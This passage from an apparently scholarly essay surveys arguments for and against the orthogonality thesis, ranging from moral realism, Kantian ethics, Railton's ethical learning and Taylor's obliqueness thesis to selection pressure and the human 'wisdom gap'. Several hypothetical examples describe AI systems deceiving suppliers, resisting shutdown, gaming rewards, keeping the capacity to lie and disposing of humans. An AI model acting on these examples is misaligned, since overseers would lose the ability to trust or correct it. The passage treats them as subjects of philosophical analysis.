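A realist can answer that the professor has missed something real, like a colour-blind physicist who knows everything about wavelengths but has never seen red. Dung holds that whatever the amoralist lacks has nothing to do with intelligence, but the realist can insist that a superintelligence would not lack it. The comparison also supports Dung's view, however, because the physicist may be the world's best expert on light. The realist still has to explain why skill at prediction and planning would supply the missing insight.

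Some realists look to mathematics for that explanation. A machine able to take over the world would certainly know calculus, they argue, and mathematical truths can't be seen or touched any more than moral ones can. If general reasoning can reach mathematical truths, it may be able to reach moral truths too. One difference is that mistakes in calculus spoil plans. A paperclip machine that gets its sums wrong makes fewer paperclips, but false moral beliefs may not reduce its output. It might not discover that those beliefs are false by checking for contradictions either, because a bad moral outlook can be consistent.

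Realists can also doubt that the machine would have a fixed goal. Engineers train modern AI systems and get whatever motives result, rather than writing goals into them directly. A machine with looser motives than the paperclip machine's might revise them on reflection, as people have learned to distrust some of the feelings of disgust that evolution gave them. And if engineers do discover how to fix a goal in advance, they can fix a good one, so the paperclip machine starts to look unlikely either way.

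This is a fair point about likelihood, but it leaves out some possibilities. Training could produce a goal that nobody chose and that reflection does not change. Engineers might also learn to build simple goals into a machine long before they can build in a complicated one, such as concern for human welfare. Reflection will improve a machine's motives only if it leads towards the moral truth, but it might just make those motives more consistent with one another.

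A forum post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, restates the realist argument in terms of tendencies. The argument is that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so if there are moral truths, they tend to have true moral beliefs. Believing that something is wrong is a good reason, and usually a motive, not to do it, so superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. This version is harder to refute because a single clever amoralist would not be a counterexample. One commenter objected that the argument doesn't establish how strong each tendency is, so it doesn't show that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

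Even the direction of the correlation between intelligence and good goals is uncertain. Suppose that true moral belief has a correlation of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, with both intelligence and good goals. The correlation between intelligence and good goals could then be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. It would be 0.25 if intelligence affected goals only by improving moral beliefs. It could be negative if intelligence also made goals worse in some other way, such as by helping agents get away with more and so learn to want more. The post's argument is incomplete without some reason to think that no such effect is large.

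### Rationality and respect for others

Immanuel Kant, Hume's most influential opponent on this question, held that acting morally is part of acting rationally. His basic principle is to act only on policies that you could consistently will everyone to follow. Suppose the paperclip machine promises to pay a steel supplier without intending to do so. The deception works only because most agents keep their promises. If everyone made false promises, no supplier would believe one. The machine is making an exception of itself, which Kant considered a failure of reason as well as of decency.

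Another form of his principle forbids treating people merely as means. Some later Kantians defend it with an argument from consistency. The machine considers its own aims worth pursuing because it chose them. The supplier has chosen aims too, so the machine has no good reason to count its own and ignore the supplier's.

If greater intelligence brought greater rationality of this kind, machines that became far more intelligent would also become far more moral. They would reject bad values their makers had given them, but they might also reject harmless values their makers wanted them to keep. People would then have less control over the machines' goals.

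*What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, suggests how greater intelligence might change an agent's goals. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal. A superintelligence trying to understand the universe might discover a god or a cosmic purpose, and the discovery might transform what it wants. Nobody understands the universe well enough to rule this out, but that gives no reason to expect such a discovery.

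The essay describes Kantians as people who think that some things are worth wanting and others are not. A reader objected in the comments that Kant's principle is purely formal and does not direct anyone towards a particular end. On that reading, even a perfectly Kantian machine might still want paperclips but refuse to lie or kill to get them. The argument would then limit how agents pursue their final goals, which is most of what matters for the safety of people nearby, while leaving the goals themselves nearly as unconstrained as Bostrom says they are.

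Bostrom's reply depends on his narrow definition of intelligence, which leaves out the richer kind of rationality. The machine can work out that its false promise would fail as a universal policy and still make it, because having everyone act that way was never its goal. It can also recognise that the supplier has aims and use that knowledge to predict what the supplier will do. A Kantian may call the machine irrational, but that does not stop it from cheating the supplier out of the steel. Bostrom says he concentrates on planning skill because it is the most useful thing to know for predicting what a system will do. Whether anyone could justify that behaviour is a separate question.

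That is enough to defend the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis, but it does not show that engineers could in practice build a broadly capable planner without giving it the richer kind of rationality. If every such planner people know how to build also had that rationality, Bostrom's distinction would be correct but make little practical difference. To show that this is the case, a Kantian would need evidence about how minds work as well as an account of what reason demands.

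Convergence on true moral values might also be bad for people. The Oxford University Press essay calls it "illicitly anthropocentric" to assume that the values a superintelligence discovers would favour humans. A machine designed to be friendly could decide that humans do not matter, and reluctantly set them aside for some higher purpose. The essay suggests that only a machine with a rich inner understanding of goals and suffering could be reliably friendly, and that this is the kind of machine whose values would converge. If so, trying to build a friendly machine could leave people worse off than not trying.

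Häggström gives a more definite example from Bostrom's book. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, under which everyone should produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains yield far less, so the machine would kill everyone. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way while about a hundred billion other galaxies become hedonium. But people could insist on this compromise only if the machine's goals came from them and not from the true morality.

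### General and instrumental intelligence

A different objection accepts Bostrom's definition of intelligence and asks whether people who warn about AI stick to it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard warning like this:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
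3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if "intelligence" is given a suitable meaning in each. In the first premise it has to mean general intelligence, the broad ability that people have and that a superintelligence has much more of. In the second it has to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. On this reading, the argument is invalid because the word changes meaning between the premises.

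They then try using the same meaning of intelligence in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people have general intelligence and do sometimes question their goals and change them. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A Go program may be unbeatable, but it has no information about anything outside the board and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent.

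People use that same ability to question what they are doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can see how robbing a bank would help it win could not also see that some things matter more than winning. They think it would be arbitrary to say that a machine could have the first thought but not the second.

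Häggström replied that no such line is needed. A superintelligence could consider any thought that a person can, including the thought that killing everyone would be bad, but it need not accept that thought. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, for example, because the claim is false. A Go machine measures good and bad by the number of games it wins, so by its standard killing everyone is not bad if the number of wins stays the same. Reflecting on its final goal usually wouldn't change that goal either, because the machine would judge any replacement by the goal it already has. Häggström concludes that all intelligence is instrumental, because he cannot think of any part of it that does not serve some goal.

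This explains how the machine could think about ethics and remain unmoved, but only if the machine has no standard of value except its own goal. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, there is another standard, and a sufficiently intelligent machine will follow it. Häggström accepts that most of his reply would then fail.

Häggström also admits that some of his reasoning is circular. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a brilliant paperclip machine could not rise above its narrow outlook and choose a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. This answer assumes that a machine can have a permanently fixed final goal, which is part of what his opponents doubt.

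Even so, a warning about risk does not require certainty on these questions. Suppose someone thinks superintelligent AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if the Tall Order is false, and no chance if it is true. If they give the Tall Order a 30% chance of being true, the overall risk is 0.7 × 20%, or 14%. Similarly, a commenter in *Superintelligence 9*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, thought people should proceed "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true, because so much could go wrong if it is. The commenter thought this despite being inclined to believe that some moral beliefs motivate by themselves.

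The same thought weakens the charge that the standard warning is invalid. A critic in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, observed that most people who worry about AI think it could escape human control, not that it definitely would. The second premise can also be a claim about what is possible. If a generally intelligent machine could escape control and could also have bad goals, there is a risk, and "intelligence" has the same meaning in both premises.

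Müller and Cannon's question about reflection is harder to dismiss, because people do change what they care about after thinking about it. They considered the answer that a machine might recognize what is right and not be motivated by it, and wondered whether an AI without motivation would be dangerous at all. But the machine in that answer does have a motivation, since its goal is to win at Go.

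Dung offers two other explanations for the difference between people and machines. The first is that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. This is not very convincing, since some people have starved themselves to death for a cause. The second is that AI systems get their goals from a process unrelated to their reasoning, while people may not. This is more plausible, but whether it is true depends on how engineers build the systems.

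Häggström's paper also describes a middle position, which he credits to Armstrong. Each possible goal is a point on a landscape, and an agent that revises its goal is a ball rolling across it. The ball can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, whereas the Tall Order implies that every slope leads down to one valley, where the true morality lies. But there might be several valleys, and the ball would end up in whichever one it started above. Greater intelligence would then change an agent's goals without always improving them. Engineers would have fewer final goals to choose from than Bostrom's thesis suggests, and they would have to find out which ones are good for people and give the machine a starting goal that leads to one of them. The agent might also keep revising its goal and never settle on one.

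### Learning facts and learning ethics

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton starts from how children learn and suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to ethical considerations. If so, engineers could not remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without damaging its general ability to solve problems.

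Babies learn largely by predicting what will happen next and correcting their mistakes. Other people are the most important part of a baby's world, so it has to learn to predict them. By about nine months, babies can work out people's goals from their actions. Later they learn that other people's desires and beliefs may differ from their own. To predict people well, a child has to represent a situation as it is for somebody else, an ability it also needs for ethics.

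Railton adds that learning requires trust. A baby that refused to rely on its eyes until it had proof that they worked would never get that proof, because it would need to use its eyes to get it. It has to begin by trusting them and become more selective with experience. Likewise, a child that trusted nobody in advance would miss the experiences that show whom to trust. Toddlers in their second year will also try to help a stranger finish a task that the stranger has failed at, without being asked or offered a reward, and they share what they gain from working with a new partner.

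By the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures object to rules from people in authority if the rules seem harmful or unfair. Railton takes this as evidence that children learn ethics partly for themselves, not just from what adults tell them.

He also looked for signs that adults use their general understanding of people when they make ethical judgements. Over several years, he gave students in his University of Michigan lectures variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one case, you could save them by beckoning to a large man, who would step onto the track and stop the trolley with his body. Between 60% and 70% of the students said you should not beckon. In another, you could wave the five workers off the track, but a sixth person would see the signal, step onto the track and die. Between 70% and 90% said you should wave.

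In both cases a gesture leads one person to his death and saves five. Railton then asked the students how they would feel about a roommate who had acted in each way. Most said they would trust the roommate less for beckoning, but waving made little difference. He suspects that the students were asking what kind of person would do such a thing. These were informal classroom polls, and Railton calls them only suggestive. The results fit his claim that ethical judgement draws on the same models of people that everyone uses to predict behaviour.

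Dung replies that none of this counts against the orthogonality thesis, which is about goals, not moral understanding. Like the ethics professor, a superintelligence might give excellent answers to ethical questions without caring about them.

This is a good answer to the part of Railton's argument about prediction, since a confidence trickster also has to see things from the victim's point of view. But Railton's argument is also about motivation. The children he describes want to help, and he thinks this willingness helps people learn as much as they do. Dung says that a critic of the thesis would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to acquire certain abilities, and that the entanglement argument does not even attempt this. That seems unfair to Railton, whose claims about trust and cooperation are at least the beginning of such an attempt.

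They are only a beginning, because an agent might cooperate as a means to something else and stop once it had learned enough. It might also benefit from cooperation without taking part. Railton mentions that ruthless, manipulative people can do well by exploiting a community others have built, though no known human community consists mainly of such people. He concludes that they could not build one themselves. A machine would not have to, since it can learn from the enormous amount cooperative people have already written. Railton notes that AI systems can learn the structure of a language just by modelling large bodies of text, while children have to learn it among people.

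In a lecture published by the University of Oxford (2022), Railton suggested that it might be enough for AI systems to have some capacity of their own to notice and respond aptly to morally relevant features of a situation. He did not credit them with moral emotions or a capacity for practical reasoning. His 2020 chapter ends with the hope, which he calls speculation, that superintelligent machines would see that people are worth more as partners than as servants, especially if the machines had developed while working with people. If that were their only reason for sparing people, the reason would last only as long as people were useful. Railton's better hope is that machines developed this way would give people's aims some weight for their own sake.

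Dung's positive evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding it for results. Engineers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become very good at collecting it. Some video-game systems have learned to score points by moving endlessly in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended, which combines real skill with a pointless aim, much as the orthogonality thesis predicts. But a game involves a narrow range of tasks, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex, real tasks from just any reward. Those are the tasks for which Railton thinks cooperation matters. A system may also learn from a reward without coming to want it for its own sake, so the reward is only a rough guide to its final goals.

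### Which versions are under threat

Only the strongest form of the realist argument directly threatens the possibility version of the thesis, because it implies that a superintelligence with bad goals cannot exist. It requires moral knowledge that intelligence guarantees and that also controls action, and Dung's amoralist makes it doubtful that such knowledge exists. The forum post's version is less ambitious, and its writer says that it does not challenge Yudkowsky's weak form of the thesis, on which some possible agent pursues paperclips intelligently. It does threaten the statistical version, because it implies that learning how intelligent an agent is should change what you expect of its goals. It threatens the practical version only if the tendency toward better goals is strong enough to outweigh whatever else shapes a machine's goals. The doubt about fixing goals in advance also bears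 on the practical version.

The Kantian argument refutes a thesis about rationality in the richer sense, which Bostrom did not put forward. The argument would count against the practical version if engineers could not build capable planners without that kind of rationality. Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence but deny it for general intelligence. Their objection therefore counts more against the practical version, which concerns the broadly capable machines that worry people, than against the thesis as Bostrom defined it.

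Railton's argument is compatible with the possibility version, as Dung acknowledges, because Railton never says that a superintelligence must be moral. He describes a tendency in agents that learn among others and depend on them. If the tendency is real, it counts against the statistical version for agents of that kind, and against the practical version to the extent that engineers build machines that learn this way.

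## The case that intelligence changes goals without making them moral

Greater intelligence might change what an agent wants without making its goals any better. A paperclip machine that became a thousand times more capable might lose interest in paperclips and still have no interest in people. Several writers defend such views, which conflict both with Bostrom's view that goals can vary freely and with the view that intelligent agents converge on moral goals.

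### Beliefs and values that do not come apart

In 2024 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the obliqueness thesis, which holds that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values, but different agents need not end up with the same ones. She argues that agents do not divide cleanly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. The thesis is named after a third direction on Bostrom's graph. Taylor rejects both orthogonality, in which an agent can become more intelligent while its goals stay the same, and what she calls diagonality, in which all goals converge as intelligence rises. She guesses that the truth lies close to the diagonal, though she admits that it is unclear what the angle would measure.

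She mainly argues against the strong form of the thesis described by Yudkowsky, which holds that an intelligent agent's only difficulty is working out how to reach its goal. The wire factory program fits that description because its preferences were consistent from the start. A less capable agent might have inconsistent preferences. For example, a trading program might prefer an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple, and pay a penny for each swap to a fruit it prefers. Anyone could offer it three swaps that leave it with the fruit it started with and three pence less. A cleverer program would detect the loss and give up one of the three preferences, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which one, so two copies of the program could end up with different preferences.

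Yudkowsky's side can correctly answer that the paperclip machine in the example has no circular preferences to repair. But an AI that engineers actually trained might start with inconsistent preferences, and its final goal would then depend on how it resolved the inconsistencies.

Taylor also argues that an observer cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its values by its behaviour alone. Suppose one machine gives a steel delivery a 50% chance of arriving. Preparing for the delivery is worth 100 to it if the steel comes, and preparing for a shortage is worth 60 if it doesn't. The two plans score 0.5 × 100 = 50 and 0.5 × 60 = 30. A second machine gives the delivery an 80% chance, but values the same two results at 62.5 and 150. Its plans score 0.8 × 62.5 = 50 and 0.2 × 150 = 30, so it makes the same choice with different beliefs and values. The machines could still have separate beliefs and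 values, since an engineer who opened them up might find a table of probabilities and a table of scores in each.

Taylor's formal model is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. The market settles on probabilities even for statements that can't be proved or disproved from the axioms. These probabilities change with further computation, as beliefs change with further thought, and they become more consistent with one another, but no proof forces them toward one particular answer. This is only an analogy for goals, because the algorithm has none.

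### When a better theory changes the goal

What an agent can have goals about depends on its picture of the world. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a machine that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined and may not be among the basic objects at all. Its goal now refers to things missing from its model, so it has to translate the goal before it can plan.

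De Blanc tested a translation method on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor four squares long and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searched for the matching of new squares to old ones that let each model best predict the other's results. In the best matching from ten runs, the ends matched the ends, the new second and fourth squares matched the old second and third, and the new middle square counted as about half of each. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

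Other goals would carry over less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, it would now score 1 for standing there and about 0.5 for standing on the middle square. It would have gained a weak preference for the middle square, which was not part of its old goal, and another method of matching might have produced a different preference.

Translating a goal is harder still when the new theory contains nothing like the old object. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) mentions an AI that wants to maximize the number of souls in heaven and then learns that heaven does not exist. Suppose it can either do nothing or run a mission that would persuade 1,000 people to live well. It used to score the mission at 1,000 and doing nothing at 0. If it is now certain that there is no heaven,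 both score 0 and its goal gives it no reason to do either. If it leaves a one-in-a-million chance that heaven exists, the mission scores 0.001, which is still more than 0, so it will keep running missions, guided by a theory it considers almost certainly false. Or it might decide that "heaven" only ever meant lasting happiness, and start building computers to simulate happy people.

The original goal does not determine which of these is right, because whoever wrote it assumed that heaven was real. Something else in the machine must decide it, such as its habits of reasoning or the way it organizes concepts, and these are likely to change as it becomes more intelligent. A defender of the strong form can reply that the machine always wanted whatever its method of translation would eventually select. This reply keeps the goal constant, but only by making it something nobody, including the machine,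 could have stated in advance.

The difficulty also weakens Bostrom's argument for goal preservation. A paperclip machine can compare a future with 1,000,000 paperclips to one with 10,000 only if it has a concept of a paperclip. In *Fully autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that the usual case for goal preservation rests on questionable assumptions about goals and values. He thinks an AI with a general understanding of the world and itself may well change its final goal as that understanding develops. Totschnig borrows Kant's idea of an autonomous agent, one that makes its own law, and asks how confident anyone could be that the law would include respect for human beings. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply from a computer scientist, adds that programmers often use "goal" for a fixed quantity that a system can measure, which is much narrower than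 the word's usual meaning.

### Values learned along with knowledge

Taylor's arguments are about agents in general, while Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a historical reason for thinking that knowledge and values are mixed together in existing minds. Living things die unless they keep finding food and avoiding harm, so evolution has given them internal substitutes for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might poison it. The taste involves both a value, because the animal dislikes it, and a prediction, because bitter things are often harmful. Eyesight likewise picks out dangers and opportunities and filters out most of the background.

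Heylighen thinks any intelligence in the real world needs values to pick out what is relevant. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in 30^60 ways, or about 4 × 10^88. No computer could examine them all, and life outside chess has far more possibilities. He concludes that a machine with a neutral picture of the world and one number to maximize would never finish examining its options.

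But chess programs play superbly, and the criteria they use to select which moves to examine concern only winning. A planner needs some way to filter its options, but it need not be an ethical one. Heylighen can answer that chess is a very narrow domain and that a filter for everything else would have to come from a richer source.

For language models, Heylighen says, that source is human writing. A model learns to predict what people write, and people seldom write in favour of murder. Asked to complete a sentence beginning "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly produce a condemnation. Asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will not propose using human flesh, because its training text contains almost nothing that would lead to that idea. He therefore holds that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

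That may explain where these models get many of their values, but it concerns one kind of system and doesn't refute the possibility version of the thesis. Human writing also includes propaganda and the speeches of fictional villains, and a model has to predict those too. And learning two things together doesn't make them inseparable. Heylighen describes a later stage of training in which human feedback adjusts the model's answers. Feedback that rewarded the wrong answers might make the model's values worse without affecting its knowledge of chemistry. Experiments on the models would be needed to show whether this happens.

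His argument does not support moral convergence either. The model's values come from the people who wrote its training text, not from its intelligence, so a more capable model trained on crueller books would presumably learn crueller values.

### Means that become ends

Taylor does not say where an agent's goals will end up, but Nick Land, a British philosopher associated with the anti-democratic neoreactionary movement, thinks he knows. He calls survival, efficiency, resources and creativity "Omohundro drives", after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who described them before Bostrom wrote about instrumental convergence. In a passage quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a 2017 blog post, Land writes that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes".

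Land argues that nature has never produced a final goal except by enlarging an instrumental one. Animals eat to stay alive, for example, and people have come to enjoy fine food for its own sake. Greater intelligence helps achieve nearly any goal, so he expects it to become the main goal of any advanced mind, which would then discard whatever goal people had given it.

The history does not support such a narrow conclusion. Even if every human goal began as a means to survival or reproduction, those means have developed into friendship, music and care for other people's children, and some people risk their lives for these. *Of Machines and Monkeys* makes two further objections. Land cannot know that there are no purposes outside nature, though he may believe it. And if he is right, people are free to choose their own goals, including the happiness of human societies.

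Heylighen also starts from evolution but reaches nearly the opposite view of AI. Animals seek resources and power because their ancestors had to compete for them. Language models have never had to survive, and companies select them for being useful. Heylighen therefore expects them to be too eager to please rather than to seek power. His argument would be weaker if people began selecting AI systems for how well they survived and competed on their own.

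Land also makes a moral argument by changing the story of Gandhi and the pill. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing would be self-defeating, because Gandhi would be trusting something more than intelligence to tell him what to do. But Gandhi could instead use his intelligence to look for a slower way to become more intelligent, one that let him examine each change before making the next.

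### Selection among competing agents

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* restates Land's view as a claim about which agents would survive. Its author agrees with Taylor that beliefs and values are entangled, but thinks values change in a particular direction. Among agents that improve themselves and compete in complex environments, those whose goals favour intelligence and keeping options open should tend to defeat those with narrow goals.

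The argument depends on the disadvantages of keeping a narrow goal. To defeat its rivals, a paperclip machine has to learn physics, economics and strategy. Each time its theory of the world changes, it has to work out again what counts as a paperclip. It has to keep pursuing paperclips even after discovering that the goal was an accident of its training, and it has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Meanwhile, its rivals pursue general ability directly.

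How much this matters depends on how much making paperclips slows the machine's growth. If the paperclip machine's resources grew by 9.9% a year and a rival's by 10%, the rival would be about two and a half times as large after 1,000 years. A ten-year head start for the paperclip machine would be enough to cancel that advantage. The machine could also reduce the slowdown by making no paperclips until it had beaten everyone else. The essay's author accepts that a machine can pursue knowledge and computing power as means, but doubts that its goal would survive so much revision in the meantime. But a machine devoted to intelligence has a similar problem, because a better theory of minds might leave the meaning of "intelligence" as unclear as that of "paperclip".

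The essay offers human history as weak evidence that goals can broaden as intelligent beings find new uses for them. People inherited an urge to explore the next valley, and now they map the radiation left over from the Big Bang. But few people make intelligence their main aim in life, so this history does not suggest that all goals broaden towards it.

Competition may not always favour intelligence. One commenter pointed out that ants are very successful, and that a world of cheap, quickly copied software might favour huge numbers of simple agents. The author replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt.

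The argument does not imply that humans would be safe. The author accepts that a real superintelligence might not care whether people survive, and thinks most of the near-term danger comes from cruder systems that could do enormous damage without reflecting on their goals.

The essay also lists observations that would count against it:

- Increasingly capable models keep the exact targets of their training through major changes in how they understand the world.
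- Self-modifying systems protect whatever goals they inherited and do not drift towards seeking more options in general.
- Agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence in complex environments.
- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or in AI systems.
- A single dominant agent fixes a narrow goal in place before competition can affect it.

Researchers could test the third in simulations now. The fifth would become visible too late to be useful. A sympathetic reader commented that the prediction was hard to make concrete enough to bet on.

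### An agent that rewrites its own goal

Competition might also lead an agent to change its goal deliberately, as when Bostrom's machine comes to value promises to win a supplier's trust. Miller and colleagues take this idea much further. In their opening story, a paperclip machine makes itself about as intelligent as a person and realizes that its programmers may turn it off, which would stop it from making paperclips. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. Later it gives a third of the weight to human flourishing. By the time it has the power to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. As with the supplier, the change helps the machine only because others can see at least part of its utility function.

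The same reasoning can favour changes that nobody would call moral, or rule out changes that people would. Suppose the machine must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, and if they cannot tell which it is, they will only raid the fields. A machine that could not lie would announce that a strong castle was strong, so attackers would know the castle was weak if the machine said nothing. If the machine loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, the honest machine loses 50 on average. A machine that everyone knows can lie cannot convince attackers either way, so it loses 20 every time and has a reason not to make itself honest.

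A series of sensible changes can even reverse the original goal. A paperclip machine and a thumbtack machine form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new standard, a universe with vastly more thumbtacks and no paperclips is better than a war, so they agree. The paperclip machine could have guarded against this by ruling out any later change that would be a loss by its original goal, but the thumbtack machine would then have had less reason to trust it.

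A more intelligent agent would presumably understand such bargains better, so its goals would depend on its intelligence. For this reason, Miller and colleagues reject what they call strong orthogonality, the claim that in any given environment, more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence. They accept weak orthogonality, the claim that each combination is possible in some environment. Yudkowsky uses "strong" for a different claim. In the final version of their paper, Miller and colleagues added "Strong" to the title and stated that nothing in the paper weakens arguments about the risks of advanced AI.

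How much an agent's goals would change depends on the other agents around it. An agent with a few powerful neighbours would probably change its goals somewhat to win their trust. Among many evenly matched agents, all barely surviving and unable to agree on limits, any agent that kept more of its old goal than its neighbours did would die. The survivors might end up with almost the same utility function, with very little weight left on paperclips. Miller and colleagues allow for other outcomes, such as a stable mixture of aggressive and passive agents.

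### What selection cannot rule out

The possibility version of the thesis is compatible with claims about what competition favours, because a paperclip machine that would lose to its rivals is still possible. Competition does matter to the practical and statistical versions, but the practical version also depends on timing. Engineers would build the first superintelligent machines, and competition would need time to weed out the ones with narrow goals. Even if a goal were certain to die out within 10,000 years, machines pursuing it could do all their harm to humanity in the first ten.

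An agent that won early might also escape competition. If it were by far the most powerful agent, it would not need to please anyone, so Miller and colleagues expect that it would not have that reason to change its goal. The selection essay calls this possibility "the real crux" and answers that a ruler without rivals would always need intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its descendants. But it could do all of that in order to make paperclips. Competition would return only if some of its descendants came to have different goals and grew strong enough to challenge it, and it would have strong reason to prevent that.

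## The case that human power has outgrown human wisdom

A paperclip machine would be dangerous because of its unusual goal. People who believe in the wisdom gap worry about humans with ordinary goals, because technology keeps increasing the damage humans can do in pursuing them. Writers have warned about this for at least a hundred years, but have disagreed about what is failing to keep up with technology.

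### A century of warnings

In *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the problem was mainly people's motives. Wolves need a fierce appetite because food is hard to find, he wrote, and domestic dogs have inherited it, so they overeat when their owners let them. People have likewise inherited an instinct for rivalry, and science has suddenly given them far more power to indulge it. Russell thought rivalry was a stronger motive than greed. He noted that two football teams could score many more goals by cooperating, but nobody would want to play like that. He believed that the men who ran big businesses felt the same way about their competitors, and that ordinary citizens cheered for their own country's side without knowing what they were supporting.

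Russell also thought that organisation had wrongly stopped at the national level. Railways and telegraphs let people run a whole country from one centre, but nothing comparable existed for the world. Still, he doubted that any technique could rescue people who did not already wish each other well. He imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with a substance that makes them benevolent. But the physiologists would have to inject themselves first, or they would prefer to get rich by making soldiers more ferocious.

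The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on American nuclear weapons, was more concerned about institutions. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) called the world "undersized and underorganized". He argued that people had used faster machines mostly to operate over larger areas rather than to do the same things in less time, because human reactions and habits limited the pace. For about 150 years, new territory and larger political units had absorbed the resulting tensions. By 1955 the areas affected were close to the size of the Earth, leaving no room to expand, a problem that kinder rulers would also have faced. He expected that existing nations would soon be as insecure in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

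Martin Luther King also emphasized motives in his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The quest for peace and justice* (1964). He spoke of a "moral and spiritual 'lag'" and quoted Thoreau's phrase "Improved means to an unimproved end". He saw the lag in racial injustice, poverty and war. Poverty was his clearest example, because he thought humanity already had the resources and knowledge to feed everyone but lacked the will.

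The astronomer Carl Sagan, in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), put more weight on foresight. One of his examples was CFCs, which well-meaning chemists developed to replace refrigerants whose leaks had made people ill and killed some of them. CFCs solved that problem because they were not poisonous. But they also reacted with almost nothing, so they lasted long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight broke them apart and released chlorine, which attacked the ozone layer.

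Sagan also described a case in which foresight might mean delaying a technology. Any technology that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. He put the chance that an impact would kill much of humanity in the next century at almost one in a thousand, and thought it more likely that somebody would misuse deflection technology. He therefore recommended tracking asteroids but putting off deflection technology for decades or even centuries, while people built political institutions they could trust with it.

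Ord combines these complaints, writing that humanity lacks the necessary "maturity, coordination and foresight". In his 2020 talk, he reasoned that natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes cannot pose much risk of extinction in any one century, because humans have survived about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99^2000, or about 2 in a billion. He put the risk to humanity's whole future at about 1% for the last century and one in six for this one, so by his estimates people are now a much greater danger to themselves than nature is. He admits that nobody can calculate such figures precisely.

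In his essay of 26 January 2026, Amodei mainly doubts society's systems, so his worry is closer to von Neumann's than to Russell's. He describes a trap in which AI offers so much money and power that governments and companies find it very hard to restrain. He is in an odd position to give this warning, because his own company is competing for the same money and power, but that does not make him wrong. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings.

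A remedy for one kind of lag may do nothing for another, so it matters which of these writers is right. If Russell was right, rivals will break any treaty as soon as they can gain by doing so. On von Neumann's view, even a world full of kind people could lack a body able to settle their disputes in time. The chemists who developed CFCs would not have foreseen the damage to the ozone layer even with better motives.

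### Why good intentions may not be enough

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have given the most detailed account of why human psychology might be unsuited to modern power. Persson outlined it in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), and *On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024) applies it to humanity's long-term prospects.

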